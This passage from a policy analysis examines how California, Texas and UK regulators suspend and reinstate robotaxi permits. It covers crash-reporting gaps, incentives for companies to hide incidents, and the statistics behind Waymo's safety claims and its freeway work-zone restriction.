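As a compromise, the Teamsters proposed a points system like California's for human drivers, who can lose their licence if they collect four points in 12 months. The DMV did not adopt the idea. A fleet drives far more than any person and would reach four points quickly, but the DMV could have counted points per million miles. Points could have triggered a formal review, with the DMV still free to decide what to do and to act sooner in an emergency. Companies and the public would then at least have known when the DMV had to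 hold a review.

### The way back

In 2023 a company could not resume deployment until the DMV verified that the company had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies" or complied with the recall. The California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* set almost the same condition for testing.

The 2026 deployment rule differs in a way that seems to favour companies. The DMV must verify that the company has "described how" it has addressed the deficiencies. Because of the words "shall lift", once the DMV accepts that a company has solved the problem, it can no longer keep the permit suspended for another reason, such as public anger.

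Describing a repair is easier than proving that it works, so the outcome depends on how much evidence the DMV wants. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data, but the rules do not specify which data. They set no minimum number of test miles or maximum failure rate, and they do not require an independent check. The DMV does not have to publish the evidence or its reasons for accepting it.

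A company adding freeways to its permit for the first time must normally drive 25,000 test miles and update its safety case, but oddly, the rules set no fixed mileage for a company that lost its freeway permission because its cars were dangerous there. The DMV can require 25,000 miles or far more, and probably would after a serious failure, but it could also accept much less.

The company's safety case comes closest to a written standard. It must describe how the company investigates incidents, finds their root causes and chooses corrections. The DMV wrote that it would refer to the safety case when it evaluated incidents, so it can check whether the company followed its own procedure. But a company with a weak procedure could follow it and still miss the fault.

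To watch for regressions, which are faults that an update introduces or brings back, the agency also plans to use the software version numbers that companies must supply when they apply to test. Regressions matter when deciding whether to lift an order because fixing one fault can cause another. For example, a car that has learned to brake sooner for cones might start braking for harmless objects on an open freeway. Evidence that a company has fixed the original fault is therefore not enough to show that the new version is safer overall.

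The DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant for a deployment permit whether its application is complete, but it has no deadline for answering a company that asks it to lift an order. The company could submit everything the agency needs and hear nothing for months. A delay caused by a staff shortage would keep repaired cars off the road without making anyone safer.

The DMV needs more discretion to suspend a permit than to reinstate one. In an emergency it may have only hours to act, and it can't foresee every kind of failure. After a suspension, it has time to write and publish the conditions for reinstatement in that case, such as a number of successful passes through work zones. This would make the reinstatement decision more predictable without tying the agency to one test for every fault.

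The return of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how demanding such a process can be. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later, after publishing its proposed requirements for public comment. Boeing had to rewrite the software so that it compared two sensors and could not keep repeating the command. Airlines had to install the changes, test the sensors, fly each stored plane once without passengers, and give pilots new training that included simulator time. Aviation authorities from Canada, Europe and Brazil took part in the evaluation, and the FAA itself inspected newly built planes before Boeing could deliver them. A 20-month process would be excessive for most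 robotaxi faults, which have killed far fewer people. But the FAA's published requirements let outsiders see what had to change before the planes flew again, and California's rules don't guarantee that a comparable list will be published.

### Texas and the United Kingdom

Texas requires much less before a company starts. Under its new permit law, Senate Bill 2807, a company seeking authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles mainly certifies its own compliance, for example that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data, and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles, but does not have to complete a set number of test miles.

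The Texas agency can suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation if driverless operation endangers the public. The rule sets no numerical threshold for that finding either. Because Texas checks so little in advance, it relies even more than California on noticing problems later and acting on them. A 2017 state law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles themselves. But with its new power, the state could issue an order after an incident like the school-bus violations in Austin.

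Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, fine the company responsible, or order it to correct a failure. California's withdrawal rules include no fines, so its DMV has no formal penalty for misconduct that does not justify taking cars off the road.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or to withhold such information in certain circumstances. It addresses withheld information more directly than California's rule against misrepresentation does. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, which may make companies and their staff more willing to talk.

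The UK also has a clearer benchmark. The government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, though officials would still have to decide how to measure this. For taxi-like services, the Act requires the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives local government a power that California's cities have sought without success.

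Most of these rules are untested. In 2025 the British government planned to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 under the Act's separate permit scheme.

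## What does the company know that the regulator does not?

A robotaxi company can usually replay an incident from several cameras within hours, search its fleet's records for similar ones, and test a fix on the recorded data. The regulator gets a written report of some incidents and has to ask for everything else. US rules now give regulators a reasonable account of most crashes, but much less information about how often cars nearly crash, why they go wrong, and whether a fix has worked.

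### What happened in the incident

The main federal source is the crash reports that companies must file under an order NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that touches nothing still counts as involved if its driving contributed to someone else's collision. The company must report the crash if the automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand.

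| Deadline | Crashes the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company hears of the crash | Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, or with less if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object |

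The company can't wait until it has verified the crash to report it, because a news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting period. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost it up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the deadlines that applied to Cruise in 2023. Companies now have five days instead of one to file a first report, and they need to update it only if they learn something materially new, by the 15th of the following month. A company that discovered something like the dragging just after filing in early October would have until 15 November to report it, about three weeks after 24 October, the date the DMV suspended Cruise. But the longer first deadline gives a company time to watch the video before it writes the report.

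A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of its automated driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Tesla did so for its robotaxi crashes, according to Fortune (2026). It later refiled its older reports without the confidentiality claim, and Electrek counted 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026. In at least two crashes, a remote operator seems to have been driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and another hit a barricade at a construction site.

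NHTSA could always read these narratives, but it could not share them. The agency wrote in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, that federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information even to state governments. California avoids this problem by requiring companies to send the full federal report directly to its DMV, and they would have to continue even if NHTSA withdrew its order.

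California also requires each deployed car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must keep the data for three years, and the DMV can ask for it along with video and the car's braking and steering commands. But the required recording can end at the impact. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian after the impact, so a recording that met this minimum could have omitted the dragging. The DMV can ask for later footage if it suspects that the footage shows something important.

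### How often similar things happen

A company does not have to file a crash report with NHTSA when its robotaxi nearly hits someone. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden on companies. It also declined to collect mileage, explaining that its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning, not to compare companies. NHTSA already expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems.

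California collects more, requiring companies with a deployment permit to report every quarter on vehicles that got stuck, certain system failures, and the miles each car drove. The first of these reports were due at the end of September 2026. Even so, the most important incidents in Waymo's freeway case could have been missing from most of the routine reports. The table uses the example of a robotaxi that drives through a closed work zone and hits nothing.

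| Source of information | Would it reveal the incident? |
|---|---|
| Federal crash report | No, because there was no impact |
| Quarterly report on stuck vehicles | No, because the car kept moving |
| Quarterly report on system failures | Probably not, because nothing broke and nobody took over |
| Quarterly mileage report | No, it would only add to the total |
| Federal defect report | Only if the company decides that its cars have a safety defect |
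| Police notice | Only if an officer sees the car and writes one |
| Request from the DMV | Only if the DMV has a reason to ask |

The report on system failures may miss much of what driverless cars do wrong. The California DMV explained that the report applies only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, and a robotaxi has no test driver. The DMV introduced it to replace "disengagement" reports, a poor measure of safety in which companies had counted every time a test car left autonomous mode, even as a precaution.

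San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, pointed out other weaknesses in the draft rules in its *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025). It warned that a company might not count a car as stuck while the car waited for a remote assistant, even for half an hour. It also asked for mileage by county and large city, but the final rule requires only a total for each car. The DMV therefore can't use the quarterly reports to calculate how often anything goes wrong per mile driven on freeways.

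Sudden braking could serve as an early warning. But under the deployment rules, the DMV gets braking data only when a company applies for a permit, not every quarter. The data would also be hard to interpret because, as SFMTA acknowledged, a hard stop may show that a car reacted well to a surprise or that it had been driving carelessly until then.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often robotaxis need human help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The number would be useful to a regulator even if it revealed little about how autonomous the cars are. If requests for help doubled after a software update, for example, the update may have made the cars worse, and the regulator could find out before anyone got hurt.

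### Why it happened

Video from outside a car can show that it broke a rule but seldom why. Land Line reported that in one of the school-bus incidents in Austin, a Waymo car consulted a remote assistant in Michigan, who gave the wrong answer, and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. On video from the bus, this would have looked like a software fault. The assistant's role emerged from an investigation by the NTSB, which had made Waymo a party to it. The cause matters because better training for assistants would not help a car that fails to recognise a school bus.

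The DMV can ask a company for the software version and all the factors that contributed to an incident. It can use version numbers to check whether a fault first appeared after an update. But to tell whether one version is worse than another, the DMV would also need to know how far the cars drove on each, which the quarterly reports do not include.

The California DMV mostly has to judge the company's own explanation. A company applying for a permit describes how its evidence supports its safety case but does not have to hand over all the evidence, which the DMV thought might be "highly technical and voluminous". Reading the code would not help much, because the parts that recognise objects have learned from data, and nobody can predict their behaviour just by reading them. An outsider would have to run the software on recordings of the incident, probably with the company's own simulator.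 The NTSB and NHTSA can investigate in more depth, but they often take months or years, and the DMV may have to act within days.

### Whether the repair works

After a software update, the company can see every time one of its cars passes a work zone or a school bus. The regulator hears only about failures that someone reports. If it hears nothing for a month, the update may have worked, the cars may have passed few work zones or school buses, or nobody may have seen the cars fail.

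Austin's school district had its own evidence because its buses carry cameras. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district recorded five more violations after the letter, according to School Bus Fleet. The violations continued even after Waymo's December recall. The NTSB is investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Talk1370 reported another on 25 March. Without the cameras, the district would have had little evidence to contradict Waymo's assurance.

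School Bus Fleet reported that the same cameras recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. That does not excuse Waymo, whose cars had already received a repair for this exact fault.

No comparable cameras covered freeway work zones when Waymo's cars returned to them in July 2026. The DMV could have got similar evidence by comparing Waymo's location records with the state's records of planned lane closures. The comparison would have shown how many closures the cars passed and how many they entered. A company whose repair worked would want the DMV to see its successes.

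### What outsiders can see

Regulators learn a lot about robotaxis from people with no formal role in overseeing them. In 2023 the DMV heard about the Cruise car's second movement from another government agency. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report, following video aired by an Atlanta television station, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to check its own footage, and it found violations going back to August. None of its bus drivers had reported any, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

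California's 2026 DMV rules make more use of such evidence. A credible report from a public agency or a member of the public, or one on a public website, can prompt a Preliminary Information Notice, a formal demand for facts about an incident. The DMV can require video, the software version, the steps taken to prevent a repeat and a list of all incidents of the same type. The list is the most useful of these, because one passenger's video could lead to a count of similar incidents across the whole fleet.

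The notice also partly closes the loophole that Cruise's silence exposed, because once the DMV has asked what happened, it can withdraw the permit if the company gives a misleading answer. But the deadline is weak. The company only has to make a "good faith effort" to reply within a reasonable time, although the DMV can shorten that time if it suspects an imminent hazard. A company could also interpret "the same type" narrowly.

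Police have been able to write notices of noncompliance since July 2026. The notice records the violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate, and the DMV can then ask for sensor data and video. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, so the DMV relies on the company to forward it within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends copies to both the company and the DMV.

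SFMTA doubted that officers would write many notices. The draft form relied mainly on a written account instead of tick boxes, so officers might have to return to the station to complete it, and the compartment for the notice might be locked. The agency also told the DMV in December 2025 that San Francisco's motorcycle and traffic officers often saw self-driving cars pull around them when they tried to close a lane, and that this was hard to document. Eleven months later, a driver on Interstate 280 filmed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, and the DMV cited the incident when it announced its freeway order (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It is unclear how much the video added to what the police reported, but a filmed incident is much harder to dismiss than a general complaint.

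Relying on outsiders gives the regulator a skewed picture. People film cars that block fire engines in the middle of a city. They are less likely to film an empty car on a freeway at three in the morning, and they can't film a remote assistant's mistake. To check whether companies are reporting all their crashes, NHTSA compares their reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. This check misses any incident that none of those sources recorded.

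### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a robotaxi drives through a work zone at night and only the company knows. If the company tells the DMV, it faces a 50% chance of a suspension costing $40 million, so reporting costs $20 million on average. If it stays silent and the DMV finds out, it faces a certain and longer suspension costing $100 million, plus $2 million in fines, which is roughly what Cruise paid in fines. Apart from the fines, these figures are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the chance of discovery. Here, staying silent costs the company less on average if that chance is below about 20%.

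| Chance of discovery | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $10.2 million |
| 20% | $20 million | $20.4 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $51 million |

Silence is cheaper on average than reporting whenever the chance of discovery is below about 20% ($20 million divided by $102 million). The fine hardly affects this threshold, and the DMV's response to an honest report matters far more. If reporting carried the same 50% chance of a penalty, but the penalty were only a freeway restriction costing $10 million, reporting would cost $5 million on average, and silence would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below 5%. The DMV's new power to restrict permits may therefore encourage companies to report honestly, as well as sparing passengers a full shutdown.

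The company can also fix the fault over the air without telling the DMV, which makes the fault less likely to be discovered later. The roads may then be safer, but the DMV can't check the repair or ask whether other companies' cars have the same fault.

Cruise's conduct doesn't fit this calculation well, because discovery was almost certain and silence made no financial sense. The calculation applies better to incidents without witnesses, but there are no known cases to test it on, because incidents that companies successfully hide don't become public.

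### Punishing silence more than the incident

One remedy is to make concealment much more expensive. In the example, with a $150 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery, silence would cost $25 million on average, so reporting would be cheaper. Federal law allows penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of reporting violations. But at the daily rate, hiding a single crash for a year would cost a company about $10 million at most. Cruise settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million.

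Cruise's fines were all for what it told or failed to tell the authorities, so there is precedent for penalizing companies over disclosure. But when violations are unlikely to be discovered, very large fines fall on only a few companies, perhaps including some that made an honest mistake. Companies afraid of such fines might also report every trivial event, making the serious ones harder to find.

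Requiring companies to report a short list of facts without being asked would help with both problems. The list could include any contact with a person, any movement after an impact, any advice from a remote assistant, and any earlier incident of the same kind. The DMV could then prove an omission without arguing about what the company meant. It could get nearly the same result under its present rules by sending a standard information notice after every serious crash.

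### Protected reporting

Aviation takes the opposite approach and reduces the penalties for people who report their own violations. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, the US space agency, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty for it. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has no power to punish pilots, which is largely why they trust it with their mistakes. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines can usually avoid a fine if they disclose a violation before the agency learns of it and then correct it.

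A similar scheme for robotaxis would probably work best for individuals. Remote assistants, contractors and engineers often see problems first, as Cruise's contractor did at the crash scene, and many of them have little to gain from hiding problems. If they could report safely to a body outside the company, problems would be more likely to come out, and the company would risk more by staying silent.

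A reporting system like NASA's would do less to change a company's own incentives. In the example, the company fears a suspension, not a fine, and the DMV could hardly promise to leave dangerous cars on the road because the company had reported the danger. It could promise to consider restricting a permit before suspending it when a company reports promptly. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. NASA can conceal which of many airlines a report is about, but so few companies run robotaxis in California that people would guess which one was involved.

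### Direct access to data

The regulator could also stop relying on companies to choose what it sees. Cars could automatically send it recordings from before and after certain events, such as an impact, a police stop or entry into a closed road. The regulator could have the right to inspect a random sample of the company's records. In the example, an inspection with a one-in-eight chance of finding the hidden incident would raise the overall chance of discovery from 10% to about 21%, enough to make reporting the incident cheaper than hiding it.

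Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets. Rivals could learn from detailed logs how a car plans its route or where it performs poorly, and an agency that holds the logs might have to release them under public-records law or might have them stolen by hackers. According to the law firm Covington, companies raised similar concerns about the outside experts whom the DMV may consult on safety cases, and the DMV replied that it would put confidentiality terms in the experts' contracts. That seems adequate for a few experts reading documents, but less so for a permanent copy of a fleet's data.

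The privacy objection is stronger. Robotaxis constantly film pedestrians, homes and other cars, and they record where their passengers go. A government store of these recordings would be useful for many purposes besides road safety, and police would ask for it. The regulator could avoid most of this problem by leaving the recordings with the company and inspecting only those it selects, with faces and number plates blurred where they don't matter.

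Regulators also have limited staff. Even for Waymo alone, no agency could watch more than a tiny fraction of trips. SFMTA wanted more reporting, but even it accepted that the DMV had to limit braking reports to a volume it could analyse. NHTSA has rejected independent verification of crash reports, partly because checking the reports first would delay them. Random inspections avoid that delay because they can take place after the company has reported. A few skilled inspectors are enough, provided that the company can't predict which records they will ask for.

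## How much does an incident prove about a fleet that crashes less than human drivers?

One incident proves little about how often a large fleet crashes, but it can prove that every car in the fleet has a particular fault. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers, so replacing them all with human-driven cars would probably injure more people in ordinary traffic. That record is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in freeway work zones, and a regulator can keep them out of those zones without stopping the rest of the service.

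### The case against withdrawal

A suspension meant to protect the public can injure people if human drivers replace robotaxis that crash less often. Nobody can identify which pedestrians were hit because a robotaxi was off the road, while a video of a robotaxi among road workers spreads within hours. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, makes a related complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected autonomous vehicles to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

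The argument depends on how much safer the robotaxis are, and on who would do the driving instead.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 in its human benchmark. Over the same distance, average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the reduction is 95%, from about 58 expected with human drivers to three with Waymo.

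For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on city streets in the same counties and divides them by the estimated miles driven there. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police.

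These adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the result. Without the last one, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and the share of Waymo's driving done overnight is about four times the average person's, according to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*.

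The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little to compare statistically. This limit matters most for the DMV's order. Analysts had a similar reservation, noting that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

### What other studies found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

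The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. That benefits the public but isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell, by 82%, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

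*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's researchers, found the largest reduction relative to human drivers in crashes with other vehicles at junctions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, which doesn't require the company's mileage, and its results are consistent with that finding.

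Insurance claims are another check, because they come from people who say a car harmed them or their property. In a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were almost as large when compared with the newest human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

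These results are about Waymo, and other fleets may be worse. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of early driverless cars in San Francisco with those of human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers and Cruise's significantly more often, although Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles. Ride-hailing companies probably left out some minor crashes, which would make the human drivers look better than they were. Even so, Cruise had a much weaker case than Waymo for claiming that removing its cars would lead to more injuries.

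### What a clean record can prove

If crashes of a given kind happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without such a crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. The true rate could be higher, but then the chance of having no crashes in *n* miles would be less than 5%.

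Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, which puts the upper bound on its fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with a rate anywhere from near zero to nearly three times that of human drivers. Average human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

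Waymo would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. It has now driven twice that distance, but it combines deaths with serious injuries in its figures and says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

One fatal crash in those 50 million miles would not have settled the question either, because the rate would have been 2 per 100 million miles, almost the same as for human drivers. A regulator that stops a fleet after one death needs a better reason than the death rate, such as evidence of a fault that will cause more deaths.

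When a company expands to a new type of road, it starts with few miles there. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, calculated human injury-crash rates on freeways ranging from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta. The table gives the number of miles a company would need to drive without an injury crash to show that it matches these rates.

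| Freeway miles without an injury crash | Upper bound per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 120 | 50 to 170 times the human rate |
| 1 million | 3 | Above the rate in both cities |
| 5 million | 0.6 | Below the rate in both cities |

The California DMV normally asks for 25,000 test miles before it adds a new type of road to a permit. That distance provides almost no statistical evidence about injuries, so the DMV has to rely on the company's safety case.

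Evidence about deaths takes far longer to gather. Awan reports that human drivers have fatal crashes 2.3 times as often on city streets as on freeways, which suggests a freeway rate of about 1 per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive roughly 300 million freeway miles without a fatal crash to show that it was doing better than human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues warn that severe crashes are often of different types from minor ones, so the company can't safely infer its fatal crash rate from its record of minor crashes.

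### Old miles and new software

The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven by earlier versions are weaker evidence about the current one, Sataua reported. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, arguing that splitting them would make the comparisons less reliable and that recent driving counts for more because the fleet has grown. Nearly a fifth of the miles were driven in the three months after March 2026, when the total was 220.6 million.

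For ordinary city driving, Waymo could largely answer Reimer by testing each version separately. The human benchmark for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 0.21 per million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 14 million miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week could cover that in under four weeks. If every car ran the same version and the fleet had no such crash in that time, Waymo could show that the version was safer than the human average without counting miles driven by earlier versions.

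Reimer's caution is harder to address for rare situations. Cars running a new software version may encounter only a few unusual work zones in the first month, and an update that improves driving elsewhere could make them worse at handling those zones.

### Thirteen entries on three days

Waymo's 13 work-zone entries in spring 2026 fell on three days, with one, five and seven cars. Unrelated mistakes by 13 drivers over six months would almost never bunch together like that. The cars on each day probably met the same closure or similar ones and made the same error.

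The record is therefore closer to three events than to 13 for estimating how often the problem occurs. If all 13 events were independent, the true average could plausibly be between about half and 1.7 times the observed number, but with only three independent events, that range widens to between about a fifth and three times the observed number.

How well the June update seems to have worked depends on whether entries are counted by car or by day. Counted by car, they fell from about one every two weeks before the pause to one every five weeks after the return. Counted by day, entries occurred on three days in about 27 weeks before the pause and on one day in the 14 weeks after the return. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of at most one such day in those 14 weeks would still have been about 54%. The apparent improvement could easily be due to luck, or to a change in how much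 the cars drove on freeways.

Because the cars share software, one clear incident may be enough to show a regulator that the fleet has a fault. Waymo recalled all 3,871 affected systems because of incidents on a few days. Measuring how often the fault appears takes many more incidents.

Correlated failures can also go unnoticed for a long time. Two fleets could each injure ten people a year on average, one in separate incidents and the other through a fault that has a one-in-ten chance each year of injuring 100 people at once. The second fleet would have a 59% chance of injuring nobody in its first five years, and its managers could sincerely present it as perfectly safe. The 3/*n* bound would mislead them because it assumes that each mile is an independent test. The strength of their evidence depends on how often the cars have met the condition that triggers the fault, which may be never.

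### What it costs to take the cars off the road

The extra injuries from a withdrawal equal the miles that move to human drivers multiplied by the difference in injury rates. In March 2026 Waymo said it drove more than four million miles a week and prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. About 55% of its driverless miles up to June were in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. If that share still holds, a full suspension in California would remove about 2.2 million driverless miles a week.

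The table assumes that human drivers take over every one of those miles.

| Human rate used | Extra injury crashes a week in California |
|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark for each city | About 9 |
| Two-thirds of Waymo's benchmark, for careful drivers | About 5 |
| Rates from Teoh and colleagues | About 2.5 |

Waymo and IIHS report similar percentage reductions in injury crashes, but the estimated cost differs almost fourfold. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes or give extra weight to the busy districts where Waymo drives most. The middle row uses an estimate, cited by Scanlon and colleagues, that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate.

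This middle estimate may be the most relevant, because many riders would switch to a professional driver who is presumably sober. Others would take a train or stay at home, and a few who had been drinking might drive themselves. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low", and Reimer wants robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" before they expand. These may be good arguments for a stricter permit. But to estimate the harm a suspension might do, a regulator has to compare the robotaxi with whatever would replace it, even if the replacement is not very safe.

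Robotaxis may also add traffic by attracting new trips or driving empty between passengers, and a suspension would remove that traffic. Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could cancel the safety benefit. But with an 82% lower injury rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose.

The freeway order affects far fewer miles. Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto, and has not published how many freeway miles it drove. If freeways made up a tenth of its California driving, or 220,000 miles a week, a ten-week restriction would move 2.2 million miles off freeways.

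The restriction would cause between one and four extra injury crashes, assuming that Waymo's 82% advantage holds on freeways and that the Phoenix and Atlanta rates are a rough range for California. Using Waymo's city rates gives about nine, which is too high because human drivers crash less on freeways. If Waymo is no safer than human drivers on freeways, the restriction would cause no extra injury crashes.

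Many riders will also stay with Waymo and take city streets. Its injury rate there, 0.67 per million miles, is slightly below the lowest human freeway rate in the study. If every rider did this and trips did not get longer, there would be about one extra injury crash over the ten weeks.

The DMV has to weigh this harm against the danger to road workers. Human drivers would have about 0.02 fatal crashes over 2.2 million freeway miles. Waymo's cars entered work zones on one day in the 14 weeks after they returned to freeways, so ten weeks would include about 0.7 such days. The restriction would save lives on balance if more than about 3% of those days led to a death.

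Nobody knows the real figure. The four known days passed without injuries, but four is too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, and the exact calculation rules out only probabilities above 53%. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a passenger in one of the cars said it was going 70 miles an hour in the closed lane. At that speed, a 3% chance of killing someone seems plausible, so the freeway order looks justified even if it causes a few more ordinary crashes. The same danger would be a poor reason to stop Waymo's city service as well, because that would lead to 25 to 90 more injury crashes over the same ten weeks.

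### A good average and a dangerous situation

Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers and the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard can both be true. If work zones accounted for one mile in 10,000, and Waymo's cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate, the fleet's overall advantage would fall only from 82% to 81%. The cars' actual entries into work zones had even less effect on the statistics, which count only crashes, because the cars hit nothing.

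This is the best argument for the power to restrict a permit, which the DMV lacked in 2023. When the agency closed freeways to Waymo, it stopped the driving with the known fault and allowed city driving to continue, where the evidence of a benefit is strongest. An even narrower order, covering only freeways with planned roadworks, would have disrupted less of the service but left workers at emergency closures unprotected.

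According to Paoletto, the DMV stressed that the entries had recurred despite corrective actions. A failed repair is evidence about how well Waymo finds causes and tests its solutions. That evidence is also relevant to Waymo's other software, because the company uses the same engineers and much the same process for it.

One failed repair can greatly reduce a regulator's confidence in a company. Suppose careful companies' repairs fail one time in ten and careless companies' repairs fail half the time. If a regulator first thought the two kinds equally likely, one failed repair would raise its estimate of the chance that the company is careless from 50% to 83%. These failure rates are invented, and work zones may be so hard that even a careful company's repair fails. But the regulator should ask for better evidence before it accepts the company's next repair, even if that repair is for an unrelated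 fault.

An untrue report does more damage because it makes the safety statistics less reliable. Waymo supplies its own mileage and crash reports, and even Teoh and colleagues had to rely on both. If a regulator caught a company hiding a crash, it could no longer be sure that the company's average crash rate was as low as reported. Insurance claims would still be useful, since injured people have good reason to file them, but they wouldn't reveal that a car had driven among workers without hitting anyone.

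### When nobody knows how far the fault extends

A narrow restriction works only if the regulator can identify the situations in which the cars are dangerous. The DMV could not do this in Cruise's case, because the cars could misjudge a collision on any street and the company had not disclosed that one of them had dragged a pedestrian.

The Waymo car that tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 raises a smaller version of this problem, since Waymo's cars might also mishandle police on city streets. Waymo's good average crash record there is only weak reassurance, because police seldom direct traffic and the cars could respond badly many times without crashing.

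For most other companies, regulators have no average crash rate to weigh against an incident. Waymo was the only company in the IIHS study that published enough mileage for a comparison, and a new company may have driven too few miles to prove much. Mistakenly suspending a small fleet also does little harm, because few miles move to human drivers. At the rates in the table, suspending a fleet that drives 20,000 miles a week would cause at most about one extra injury crash every three months, even if its cars were as safe as Waymo's.

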